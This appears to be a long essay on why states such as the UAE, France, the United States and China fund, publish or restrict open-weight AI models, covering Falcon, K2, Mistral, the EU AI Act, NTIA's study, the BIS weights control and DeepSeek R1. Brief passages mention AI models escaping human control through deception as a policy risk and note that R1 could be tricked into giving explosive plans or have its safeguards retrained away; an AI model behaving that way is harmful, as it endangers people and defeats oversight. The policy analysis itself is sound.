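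A new K2 Think, built on the new base model, followed in January 2026. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls it "fully sovereign" and says that the university's own institute curated all the data, though some of the data came from elsewhere, including science questions from Nemotron, a collection published by the American chip maker Nvidia. The American AI chip maker Cerebras co-announced the launch, which MBZUAI (2026) called a milestone for the UAE's "technological sovereignty". "Sovereign" here means that MBZUAI can retrain the model without anyone's permission, although it still needs chips made by other companies.

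The UAE was still releasing open models on 3 September 2026, when MBZUAI (2026) launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. MBZUAI described all six as fully open, with code and training data as well as weights. But the largest model's card, Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, says that MBZUAI has published the final weights and will release the data and training code. The card also claims that the model is competitive with closed frontier models on some tests of long, multi-step tasks.

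An early version of the 32-billion-parameter Horizon did much worse against its Chinese competition. Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* compares it with Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.8-27B. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Horizon scored 36.6 and Qwen 79.8. The gap was narrower on graduate-level science questions, where Horizon scored 82.3 and Qwen 90.5. MBZUAI may improve this version, but on these figures the model was well behind the best free models as well as behind the closed ones.

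### Chips from Washington

The UAE has also tied itself closely to the leading state. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, after G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment. When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. A week later OpenAI, G42 and several other companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on the same site. In November the US government authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

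The UAE's interest in open weights didn't fade after these deals, which suggests that lack of access to the best closed models wasn't its only reason for supporting them. TII launched Falcon-H1 the day before the Stargate announcement, and G42, a partner in OpenAI's data centre, helped launch K2 Think four months later. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI officially launches K2 Think V2 with mobile apps* reports that MBZUAI also offers free apps for its model, as an alternative to the paid services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

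Spolsky argued that demand for a product rises when the price of its complements falls. By that reasoning, the UAE's open models and data centres fit together, and the country has more to gain from free models as its data centres grow. If its openness instead comes from trailing the leading states, it should become less open as it catches up.

The deals, as well as a wish for independence, may help explain why MBZUAI dropped Qwen. Washington had spent years pressing G42 to cut its Chinese ties, and a national model built on Alibaba's weights was awkward for a state seeking American chips. MBZUAI also had technical reasons, because it wanted a fully open model and Alibaba doesn't publish its training data.

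American export rules may have given the UAE another motive to publish. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration proposed to limit chip exports to most countries, including the UAE, which was in the rule's middle tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the rule would also have controlled the weights of advanced models trained on American hardware, unless the developer published them. That gave middle-tier countries an incentive to publish. This incentive can't explain much of the UAE's record, though. The controls on weights began at 10²⁶ operations, about 26 times what Falcon 180B had needed, and the UAE had already been publishing for two years when the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

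### Mistral and the AI Act

France funded open models before Mistral existed. An international research project used France's public supercomputer near Paris to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that anyone could download from July 2022. In June 2023 President Emmanuel Macron promised €500 million to create AI "champions", and the government opened a fund of about €40 million for shared open resources such as data sets and models.

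Three French researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded Mistral that April. On 27 September it released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0. The model had about 7 billion weights but beat the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on every test Mistral reported. Mixtral 8x7B followed in December and matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on most of Mistral's tests. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 by then, so Mistral was still behind, but within eight months of its founding it was publishing some of the best open models in the world.

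Meanwhile, in negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing these duties. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first.

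The three governments wanted lighter rules for closed models as well as open ones, though many people remember their position as a defence of open models. Mistral's lobbying did stress openness, and one of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. But Germany's leading developer at the time, Aleph Alpha, sold mostly proprietary models. The paper shows that France wanted to protect its developers while they were behind, but not that it wanted them to publish their models.

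Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept binding duties but exempted open models from some of them. A developer qualifies if it licenses the model for anyone to freely use, change and share, and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It then doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that regulators and customers can otherwise require. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Guidance from the European Commission in July 2025 excluded models licensed only for research or non-commercial use and models that the developer charges for.

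The exemption stops at models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents, even if the weights are free. Falcon 180B shows where the line falls:

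$$6 \times (1.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{24}$$

Falcon 180B's training compute was 38% of the threshold, so a developer who used the same amount would avoid the heavier duties. The same model trained on 9.3 trillion tokens would reach the threshold.

Computation is a crude measure of danger, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with fewer operations, but it still measures the model rather than Europe's position. The EU trailed the United States throughout, and it put its heaviest duties on the strongest models regardless of who made them or whether they were open. This is some, though not strong, evidence for the hazard explanation, because in 2023 the models above the threshold were mostly American and the law put little burden on Europe's own developers at first.

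Macron still disliked the deal, and three days after it was reached he warned that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. The French government was therefore more permissive than the law that bound it, and the company it had defended had a policy that differed from both.

### Mistral keeps its flagship

On 26 February 2024, before the European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act, Mistral released Mistral Large as a hosted service without publishing its weights. Among models offered as hosted services, it ranked second to GPT-4 on a widely used test of general knowledge, according to Mistral's own figures. Microsoft agreed to sell the model through its cloud and invested €15 million in Mistral. Several members of the Parliament were angry because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's open and independent alternative to the American companies when it asked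 for lighter rules.

Mistral has mixed open and closed releases since. Its main models show how often the terms changed:

| Release | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Open weights, commercial use free |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Open weights, commercial use free |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Hosted access, weights withheld |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Open weights for research, commercial use by paid licence |
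| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Weights withheld |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Open weights, commercial use free |

Mistral closed its flagship model when it was near the top and opened it again after DeepSeek and Alibaba had published stronger models for free. This is roughly what the economic argument predicts for a company, though Mistral may have had other reasons in 2025, such as winning back developers. Chavez's index of government-backed projects, in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, lists six that started wholly or partly from Mistral's models, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. The most recent of the six, Poland's PLLuM, dates from February 2025.

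The French government supported Mistral through all of these changes. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, was an early shareholder and remained one. Just before the AI summit that France hosted in Paris in February 2025, Macron told television viewers to download Le Chat, Mistral's hosted chatbot, instead of ChatGPT. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to give its staff access to Mistral's models, running on French infrastructure. The ministry needed control over where the models ran, and a private contract could provide that as well as publishing the weights could.

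The summit itself did promote openness. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration whose aims included open AI, while the United States and Britain declined. France also helped launch Current AI, a foundation with an initial $400 million for AI in the public interest, including open data and tools. But Macron's largest announcement was €109 billion of investment, mostly private and mostly for data centres. The UAE was to provide between €30 billion and €50 billion of it for a campus in France, so the two trailing states were now buying computing capacity together.

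France fits the first prediction, since it has encouraged and funded open weights and has not restricted them. But it has also given public money and political support to a company whose best model was closed for much of the period. A government that valued openness for its own sake would have attached conditions to that support.

### Are national models a waste of money?

Some supporters of open models criticise the strategy. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) advises middle powers, meaning states with strong technology sectors that cannot compete at the frontier, not to train national language models from scratch. It argues that a frontier-scale model costs billions of dollars, that a government-led one would almost certainly fall behind within months, and that the country would still depend on foreign chips and cloud services. It argues that the money would do more good spent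 on data, software tools or help for domestic companies.

The Emirati record supports the point about speed. Falcon 40B led the open models for less than two months, and few people still use it. K2-V2 was compared with Chinese models that were already more than half a year old. The institute's own example of better spending is scikit-learn, a free machine-learning toolkit that came out of a French public research institute. It has had more than 3.8 billion downloads and runs on ordinary computers.

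The institute prefers that countries adapt existing open models to their own language and needs, and it names the UAE as one that has. The first K2 Think was built that way, but MBZUAI had switched to its own base model two weeks before the paper appeared. Ukraine follows the advice more closely. Its acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, writes in the foreword that the national model uses Google's open Gemma because sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer".

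The institute itself replies that the capacity to build models, from scratch if necessary, is valuable, and that the finished model matters less than the people who learned to make it. Engineers can't easily keep that skill without training a large model from time to time. A country that only adapts Gemma or Qwen may find that it can't build its own models when Google or Alibaba stops publishing. On this reasoning, Falcon and K2-V2 look more like expensive practice for engineers than failed competitors to GPT. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the skill engineers could have learned by building a smaller, cheaper model. TII's shift to small Falcons suggests that it thought they could learn quite a lot.

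The other reply is that a national model need not be the best to be useful. A ministry that loses access to a foreign service would much rather have last year's capabilities than none. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes sovereignty as continuity in a crisis and uses the UAE to argue that insisting on local infrastructure can make a service less resilient. Having the weights helps because a government can keep copies in several countries, whether or not it has published the model.

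Some of the case for domestic open models also comes from people who sell them. Hrant Kostanyan, who works for Reflection, an American developer of open models, calls investment in domestic open models a matter of economic sovereignty in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Kostanyan notes that three providers handle roughly 88% of the AI requests that American businesses send from their own software. That concentration is real despite Kostanyan's commercial interest, and an independent supplier anywhere has some value to every country, including those that didn't fund it.

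### Two suppliers tighten

The risk of depending on foreign models became more concrete in 2026. In June the American government put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then reversed the decision. In October China drafted export controls that could cover its leading models.

Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, describes three quick responses to the June decision. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as one that no border could block. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day after that. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare says the timing was no coincidence. That is plausible for the marketing, but nobody trains such a model in a few days, so work on all three must have been well under way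 before the decision.

None of these responses came from Paris or Abu Dhabi, and there is no clear sign that the decision influenced either government. K2 Horizon came out less than three months later, but it was probably coming anyway, since MBZUAI had already promised in January to keep building fully open models "across all scales".

The American decision may have mattered more for countries that publish no open models. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan says calls for AI sovereignty have multiplied and much of the world will now lean, "at least on the margin", toward Chinese open models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that this exchanges one dependency for another. The new dependency is milder, though, because users of Chinese weights can lose access only to future versions.

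Events in October showed that future versions could be at risk. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri sees the Chinese draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open weights and considers what it means for countries seeking AI sovereignty. Catherine Thorbecke is calmer in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing isn't shutting off the supply but is making clear that it can. Thorbecke thinks a cut-off would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own industry.

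The UAE would have been exposed if MBZUAI had kept building K2 Think on Qwen. MBZUAI's own base model was already ten months old when the draft appeared, so the draft can't have caused the switch, but it made the switch look prudent. Mistral trains its own models and was less exposed from the start. Projects in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland began with Mistral's weights. Their supplier is still foreign, but it is in the EU and subject to the same law.

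### Independence or catching up

*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes AI sovereignty as a state's control over how AI is built, deployed and governed within its borders. A state that wants this control does not need to publish its own weights, and catching up gives it no reason to change its policy. But a state that publishes weights to catch up should lose interest in publishing as its models improve.

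France's policy fits a desire for independence better than a desire to promote open models. Its government backed Mistral when the company published its best model, when it withheld its best model, and when it published again. Mistral's release policy changed, but it remained a French supplier. Macron's praise for Le Chat makes sense if he wanted fewer people to use ChatGPT, but would be odd if his aim was to spread free weights.

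The UAE's motives are harder to identify. Independence helps explain why MBZUAI trained its own base model, but not why it released the model to everyone and promised to publish the data and code. Prestige and the hope of attracting researchers explain that better, and both matter more to a country that is behind. Abu Dhabi has not put independence first in its other decisions either, since it has made its data centres depend on Nvidia's chips and US government licences. It seems to want good relations with the leading supplier and a model of its own in case those relations worsen.

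Danger has hardly been a factor in either case, because both countries' models have mostly trailed the best free ones. In MBZUAI's safety tests, K2 Think V2 refused 89.5% of requests to write exploits, up sharply from the previous version. MBZUAI still rated the model's overall risk in the category covering privacy and physical safety as critical, and released it anyway. Anyone who wanted help with hacking could already download a stronger model from China, so the release probably added little risk, and a government worried only about danger would have had no reason to object. Neither France nor the UAE has yet had to decide what to do with a model that is more dangerous than the free alternatives.

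## October 2023 to January 2025: the United States considers limits on weights

American companies built the strongest models in 2023, so the US government had to think about dangerous open models before France or the United Arab Emirates did. If leading states restrict release, that pattern should have appeared in the United States during the fifteen months from October 2023, when most people thought its lead was large. In that time the government ordered a study of open weights and wrote its first export control on model weights, but neither led to a limit on publishing weights.

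### A lead of about two years

Informed people in 2024 usually put the American lead over China at two years or more. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in April that Chinese companies were possibly two years behind. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in May that the lead was two or three years, but by December he was saying that China had caught up in the previous six months. These were opinions, so we can't compare them directly with the three-month lead estimated from benchmark scores in December 2026.

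The claim depends on what officials believed, and they heard the argument for restriction. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, told the government that the United States led its adversaries and that countries with weaker models gain the most from downloading foreign ones. The United States was restricting chip sales to China to slow its training of large models, but a Chinese laboratory that could download a finished American model didn't need the chips to train one. Withers noted that leading Chinese laboratories had already used the design and training process of Meta's Llama to build models of similar quality.

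The best American open models trailed the best American closed ones by about a year, according to a November 2024 estimate by Epoch AI. They were still worth a lot to rivals, although a leader usually loses little when its companies give away second-rank models. The government's own study, NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, found that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries.

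### What the executive order required

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry, to make developers of very large models report to the Commerce Department. Until the department set its own definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of their safety tests.

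The general threshold was ten times the one at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. No known model had reached it. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, then the strongest model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The reporting duty was the same for open and closed models. It counts as monitoring on the scale from funding to banning, because a company that had reported could publish its weights without asking permission.

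The order treated open weights separately and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study them. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, carried out the study. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its findings on 30 July. A week earlier, Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, which roughly matched the best closed models on many of Meta's tests.

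The study covered what the order called dual-use foundation models. These are general models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or escaping human control through deception. NTIA left out models with fewer than 10 billion weights. It admitted that this cutoff was awkward because better training methods keep letting small models match older, larger ones.

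### NTIA's test for a restriction

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) judged open models by their marginal risk. A danger counted only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater when the weights are public than when the same kind of model is closed.
2. It is greater than the danger from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
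3. It comes from models that developers have yet to publish and goes beyond the danger from weights already in circulation.

For example, criminals can get convincing phishing emails from closed models as well as open ones, so the first condition holds only to the extent that closed developers catch and ban those users. People also wrote phishing emails before AI, so only the extra speed and quality count under the second. If last year's open models write them nearly as well, the third condition fails, and stopping the next release would achieve little.

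The reason for the third condition is that nobody can recall published weights. NTIA's example was Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral distributed through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Under this condition, each release also makes later restrictions harder to justify, because it raises the level that the next model must exceed.

By this measure, the evidence of harm was weak. NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, helped people with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than information on the internet already did. In cybersecurity, it cited a case where Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details, but it could not tell how much open models added to the tools hackers already had. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights or promising never to restrict them.

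NTIA saw a risk in waiting for better evidence, because researchers mostly test models that are already out, and proof that a model is too dangerous to publish may arrive after its publication. Open models tended to match the abilities of closed ones within months or years, so alarming abilities in a closed model were an early sign of what open models would be able to do. NTIA therefore wanted to monitor closed models, with independent or government audits of some, especially those stronger than the best open ones.

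Closed models give officials advance warning only while open models trail them. If a developer published the weights of the world's best model, officials would have no earlier closed model to learn from. NTIA's case for patience depended on the gap between open and closed models, and the agency advised the government to keep measuring it.

NTIA also advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds it had set in advance, and be ready to restrict access or take other measures if a risk crossed one. NTIA proposed no numerical thresholds. Under this approach, the government would need evidence that future open models carried substantially more marginal risk than those already available before restricting them, and it would also have to consider their benefits. In the meantime, NTIA recommended supporting open models while keeping the option to restrict certain classes of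 weights.

This standard fits the hazard explanation because none of its three conditions concerns whether a country leads or trails. A trailing state could apply them just as well as a leading one.

### The geopolitical arguments

NTIA did consider the country's position relative to its rivals when it discussed foreign policy. It set out the argument that a rival that downloads an American model saves the cost of training one and can spend the money on products, staff or other technology. Under this argument, the rival's engineers also learn how the model works, and its armed forces can use the model without the American developer seeing what they do. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign governments who were using its models, and that it could not have done so if they had been running the weights themselves. NTIA also noted that these hackers had chosen closed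 models even though open ones were available.

However, NTIA argued that open American models could make other countries less inclined to build their own or to use China's. Companies and governments that built on American weights would also be more likely to follow American technical standards. France, Poland, South Korea and other friendly countries wanted open AI to flourish. A ban on open weights might push the world toward separate internets with different rules about which models people could download.

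Both sets of arguments are about keeping the American lead, but they differ on whether publishing weights gives that lead away or turns it into influence. A leading state that cares only about its position can therefore favour open weights if it expects that someone else would otherwise supply the world with models. NTIA couldn't say which effect was larger, and called the contribution of American open models to rivals' military research unknown.

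Withers suggested a compromise. The United States could encourage the spread of models at or slightly above China's level, to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and discourage the release of anything much better. The limit would need constant adjustment as China's models improved. The government would also need the power to stop the release of the best models, which it had not yet claimed.

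Some members of Congress wanted to give the Commerce Department the power to control exports of AI systems. The ENFORCE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in May 2024, would have done this. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), the bill could in effect have stopped American developers from releasing open weights. In November 2024, after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama, the committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, said the bill was needed to "keep American AI out of China's hands". This is the motive that the rank explanation attributes to leading states. The full House never voted on the bill.

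### The control on weights

On 13 January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the AI Diffusion rule. The rule, which would have limited chip exports to the UAE, also contained what ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* calls the first export controls on AI models.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes the control on weights, which applied to closed models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any other country, and BIS would normally refuse one unless the destination was on a list of close allies. The control also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on American chips. Companies headquartered in the allied countries could receive weights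 without a licence if they met certain conditions, including security requirements for some storage locations.

The control limited where model weights could go but did not restrict hosted access, so a customer in Warsaw could still query a model running in Virginia.

Published weights were exempt, however large the model. They also affected which closed models needed a licence, because BIS exempted any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one. It measured power by training operations. If $O$ is the number of operations behind the largest published model, the floor for control was

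$$F = \max(10^{26},\ O)$$

In January 2025 the largest published model was probably Llama 3.1 405B. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it. That was below the fixed threshold of 10²⁶, so the fixed threshold was the lower limit. BIS believed no existing model exceeded it.

Suppose two American companies have closed models, one trained with 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations and the other with 2.1 × 10²⁶, and somebody publishes larger and larger models. Only the first row of this table uses a real published model.

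| Largest published model | Floor | Closed model of 1.9 × 10²⁶ | Closed model of 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | No licence needed | No licence needed |

In the second row, the two closed models differ by about a tenth in training compute and are probably hard to tell apart in use, yet only one needs a licence. The floor moved because a third developer published its weights, and neither company did anything to change its own position. The exemption depended on what was available, not who had made it, so that developer could have been Chinese.

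A separate allowance covered closed models built on published ones. A company could add up to 10²⁵ operations of its own training, or 10% of the training operations if that was more, without coming under the control. With a published base of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it could add about 2 × 10²⁵. If it added 5 × 10²⁵, it would need a licence to export the result.

The moving threshold is consistent with both explanations, because a closed model worse than the freely available ones adds little danger and gives its owner no lead to protect.

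But the floor, like the EU's threshold, took no account of better training methods. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, beat Llama 3.1 on most of DeepSeek's tests after training with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama 3.1's total. Its release did not raise the floor. If Chinese developers had gone on to publish models as good as the best closed American ones, trained with similarly little computation, American companies would have needed licences to export models no better than the free ones.

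### A licence for one customer, none for everyone

Because published weights were exempt, a company could have posted a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations online for everyone, including the Chinese army, without a licence. It would have needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused, to send the same weights to a single company in Warsaw. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemption left most open development outside the controls.

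The rule exempted published weights, but few companies would have published theirs to escape it, since a developer that plans to charge for its model won't give it away to avoid some paperwork. The rule also placed little burden on the companies it covered, because they already kept their best weights secret and it mostly forbade transfers to places where they had reason to fear theft.

BIS cited both hazards and the United States' rank as reasons for acting. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites intelligence assessments that advanced models could help rivals' armed forces, make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in technology. But a published model of the same size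 as a controlled one would have posed more of each danger and given away more of the lead, so neither hazard nor rank alone explains why published models were exempt.

### Why open weights escaped

Lobbying is an obvious possible explanation for US policy on open weights in this period. Meta and several investment firms campaigned for open models throughout, and companies fought hard over a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. Critics said that nobody could shut down weights after release, so the bill's author narrowed that duty to copies the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it regulated models by their size instead of by how people used them.

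The evidence that lobbying mattered is weaker at the federal level. BIS issued the Diffusion rule even though much of the industry warned against it. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia opposed the rule. The industry's complaints were mainly about chips, where far more money was at stake, and an administration that overrode Nvidia could have overridden Meta. Lobbying may have made officials more cautious about open weights, but it can't be the whole explanation.

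Officials also had a legal reason for caution. American export rules had long exempted published information, except for some encryption software, so officials who wanted to control open weights would have had to write a new exception and defend it in court. Requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, meaning that the state decides in advance what people may say, and American courts are very suspicious of such restraints.

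It is unsettled whether the First Amendment protects weights. The 1999 ruling that source code was protected speech is less secure than people often assume, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and never issued a new decision. A different appeals court held in 2000 that source code was protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits weights badly, because a training process produces them and, as Withers pointed out, nobody can read them. A third appeals court decided in 2001 that the government could ban the posting of a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed. Officials could make the same argument about a model that writes exploits. But researchers publish weights partly to show other researchers what they have done, which looks more like speech.

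Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question still open but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections however it is answered. The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the film was unprotected. A licensing office for weights that worked this way would have needed convincing evidence about each model within weeks, which the government didn't have in 2024.

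Controlling exports of closed weights avoided most of this. A company that copies a secret file to its own data centre abroad has a much weaker claim to be engaging in speech, because it isn't addressing the public. The law therefore helps explain why the rule took this form. It is less helpful in explaining why the government showed so little interest in going further, since an administration convinced of the danger could have asked Congress for a new power and tested it in court.

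The lack of evidence explains that better. NTIA gave this reason itself, it was consistent with what researchers knew at the time, and nothing revealed in the next six months would have met NTIA's three conditions. The Llama report in November showed that Chinese researchers had used an American model, but a restriction could not have undone that model's release.

Officials also had to consider what foreigners would use if the United States restricted weights. CNAS argued that the real choice was whether the world would rely on American AI or on China's increasingly capable open models. NTIA had already made a milder version of this argument, and by the time CNAS wrote, Alibaba's Qwen models were competing with Llama. If American companies had stopped publishing weights, developers abroad would have lost some quality for a few months and then moved to the alternatives.

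The weak evidence and the fear of Chinese competition were probably the main reasons the United States did not restrict open weights. They reinforced each other, because a restriction with an uncertain benefit is hard to defend if it drives users to a rival's models. As of December 2026, the evidence of danger is much stronger, but Chinese models are also much more capable.

### The control that nobody enforced

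President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Officials called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". In the same announcement they warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, so they still wanted to hold China back.

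The rule stayed on the books for eighteen months after that announcement, which people often treat as its end. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a May 2026 decision by Congress's auditors, found that the rule was still legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of advanced weights to keep checking whether the rule covered them. BIS did not formally remove the control on weights until 19 November 2026. The regulation that removed it, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), also tightened the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

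The second prediction, that leading states restrict release, is wrong for these fifteen months. United States officials knew their country was ahead and had heard the argument that open weights help those behind. They still recommended monitoring, and the one control they wrote exempted published weights. The timing is further evidence against the prediction, because the lead looked larger in early 2024 than it has since, so a government that cared mainly about rank had the most to protect then.

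The control on closed weights is some evidence that a leading state was guarding its advantage, since BIS was trying to keep the best American models out of rivals' hands. But the control did not address release. A stronger argument is that restriction was coming, because the ENFORCE Act had support in Congress and NTIA had kept the option open. However, NTIA tied that option to new evidence of danger, so using it on those terms would have fit the hazard explanation.

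The period still isn't strong evidence for that explanation. A government worried only about danger would have left the open models of 2024 alone because they weren't very dangerous, and a government that wanted American models to win users abroad would have done the same. The two governments would have disagreed only about an open model that was both popular and dangerous, and American companies had not yet published one.

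## 2025: China and the United States both promote open models

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model four months earlier with o1, but kept o1's weights and training method secret.

DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". In the company's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition and o1 solved 79.2%. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. A month earlier, OpenAI had shown results from o3, a stronger successor to o1. The United States was therefore still ahead in general capability, but its lead was months rather than the years many officials and investors had assumed.

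*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the best open model from each region on a public ranking where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. China had already passed the United States on that ranking in December 2024 with DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1.

### What DeepSeek gave away

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it with almost no conditions. DeepSeek also allowed customers to train other models on R1's answers, whereas OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' answers to train competing models. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, which were improved versions of Qwen and Llama models whose weights Alibaba and Meta had published. DeepSeek made them by training those models on R1's answers.

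Hosted access to DeepSeek's model was also cheap. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1. DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19, about a twenty-seventh as much.

DeepSeek also explained its method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how an early version, R1-Zero, learned to reason without human-written solutions. The model received a problem whose answer a program could check, and wrote 16 attempts. The program gave each attempt a reward $r_i$, and training compared that reward with the rest of the group:

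$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts with positive values more likely and the others less likely. This method raised R1-Zero's score on the mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

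The case for laggards publishing depends on leaders learning little from them. That was less certain with R1, which DeepSeek released with a recipe for one of the most valuable techniques in the field. But OpenAI already had a working method of its own. Companies that had not yet matched o1, including Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, probably learned more from R1 than OpenAI did.

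Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. They acknowledged that people could trick R1 into giving workable plans for making explosives, or retrain a public copy to remove its safeguards. Neither Beijing nor Washington restricted the weights over these risks.

### The response in Beijing

On the day R1 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium on government policy at the invitation of Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes him sitting among academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates. DeepSeek had earned the invitation with V3, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. It was the company's first major political recognition.

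Four weeks later, on 17 February, DeepSeek and Alibaba attended a larger meeting with President Xi Jinping. Xi heard from the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD and other private companies, according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise* says that confidence in private business had been weak since the crackdown on technology companies in 2021. DeepSeek's success had since helped start a rally in Chinese shares in Hong Kong, and Xi held the meeting then to build on the good news. Most of the companies there had nothing to do with open weights, so the meeting is better evidence that Beijing valued DeepSeek as a successful private company than that it valued free release.

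Local governments quickly adopted DeepSeek's models. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 count of at least 72 local government agencies using their own versions. They also cite reports that some DeepSeek executives faced travel restrictions.

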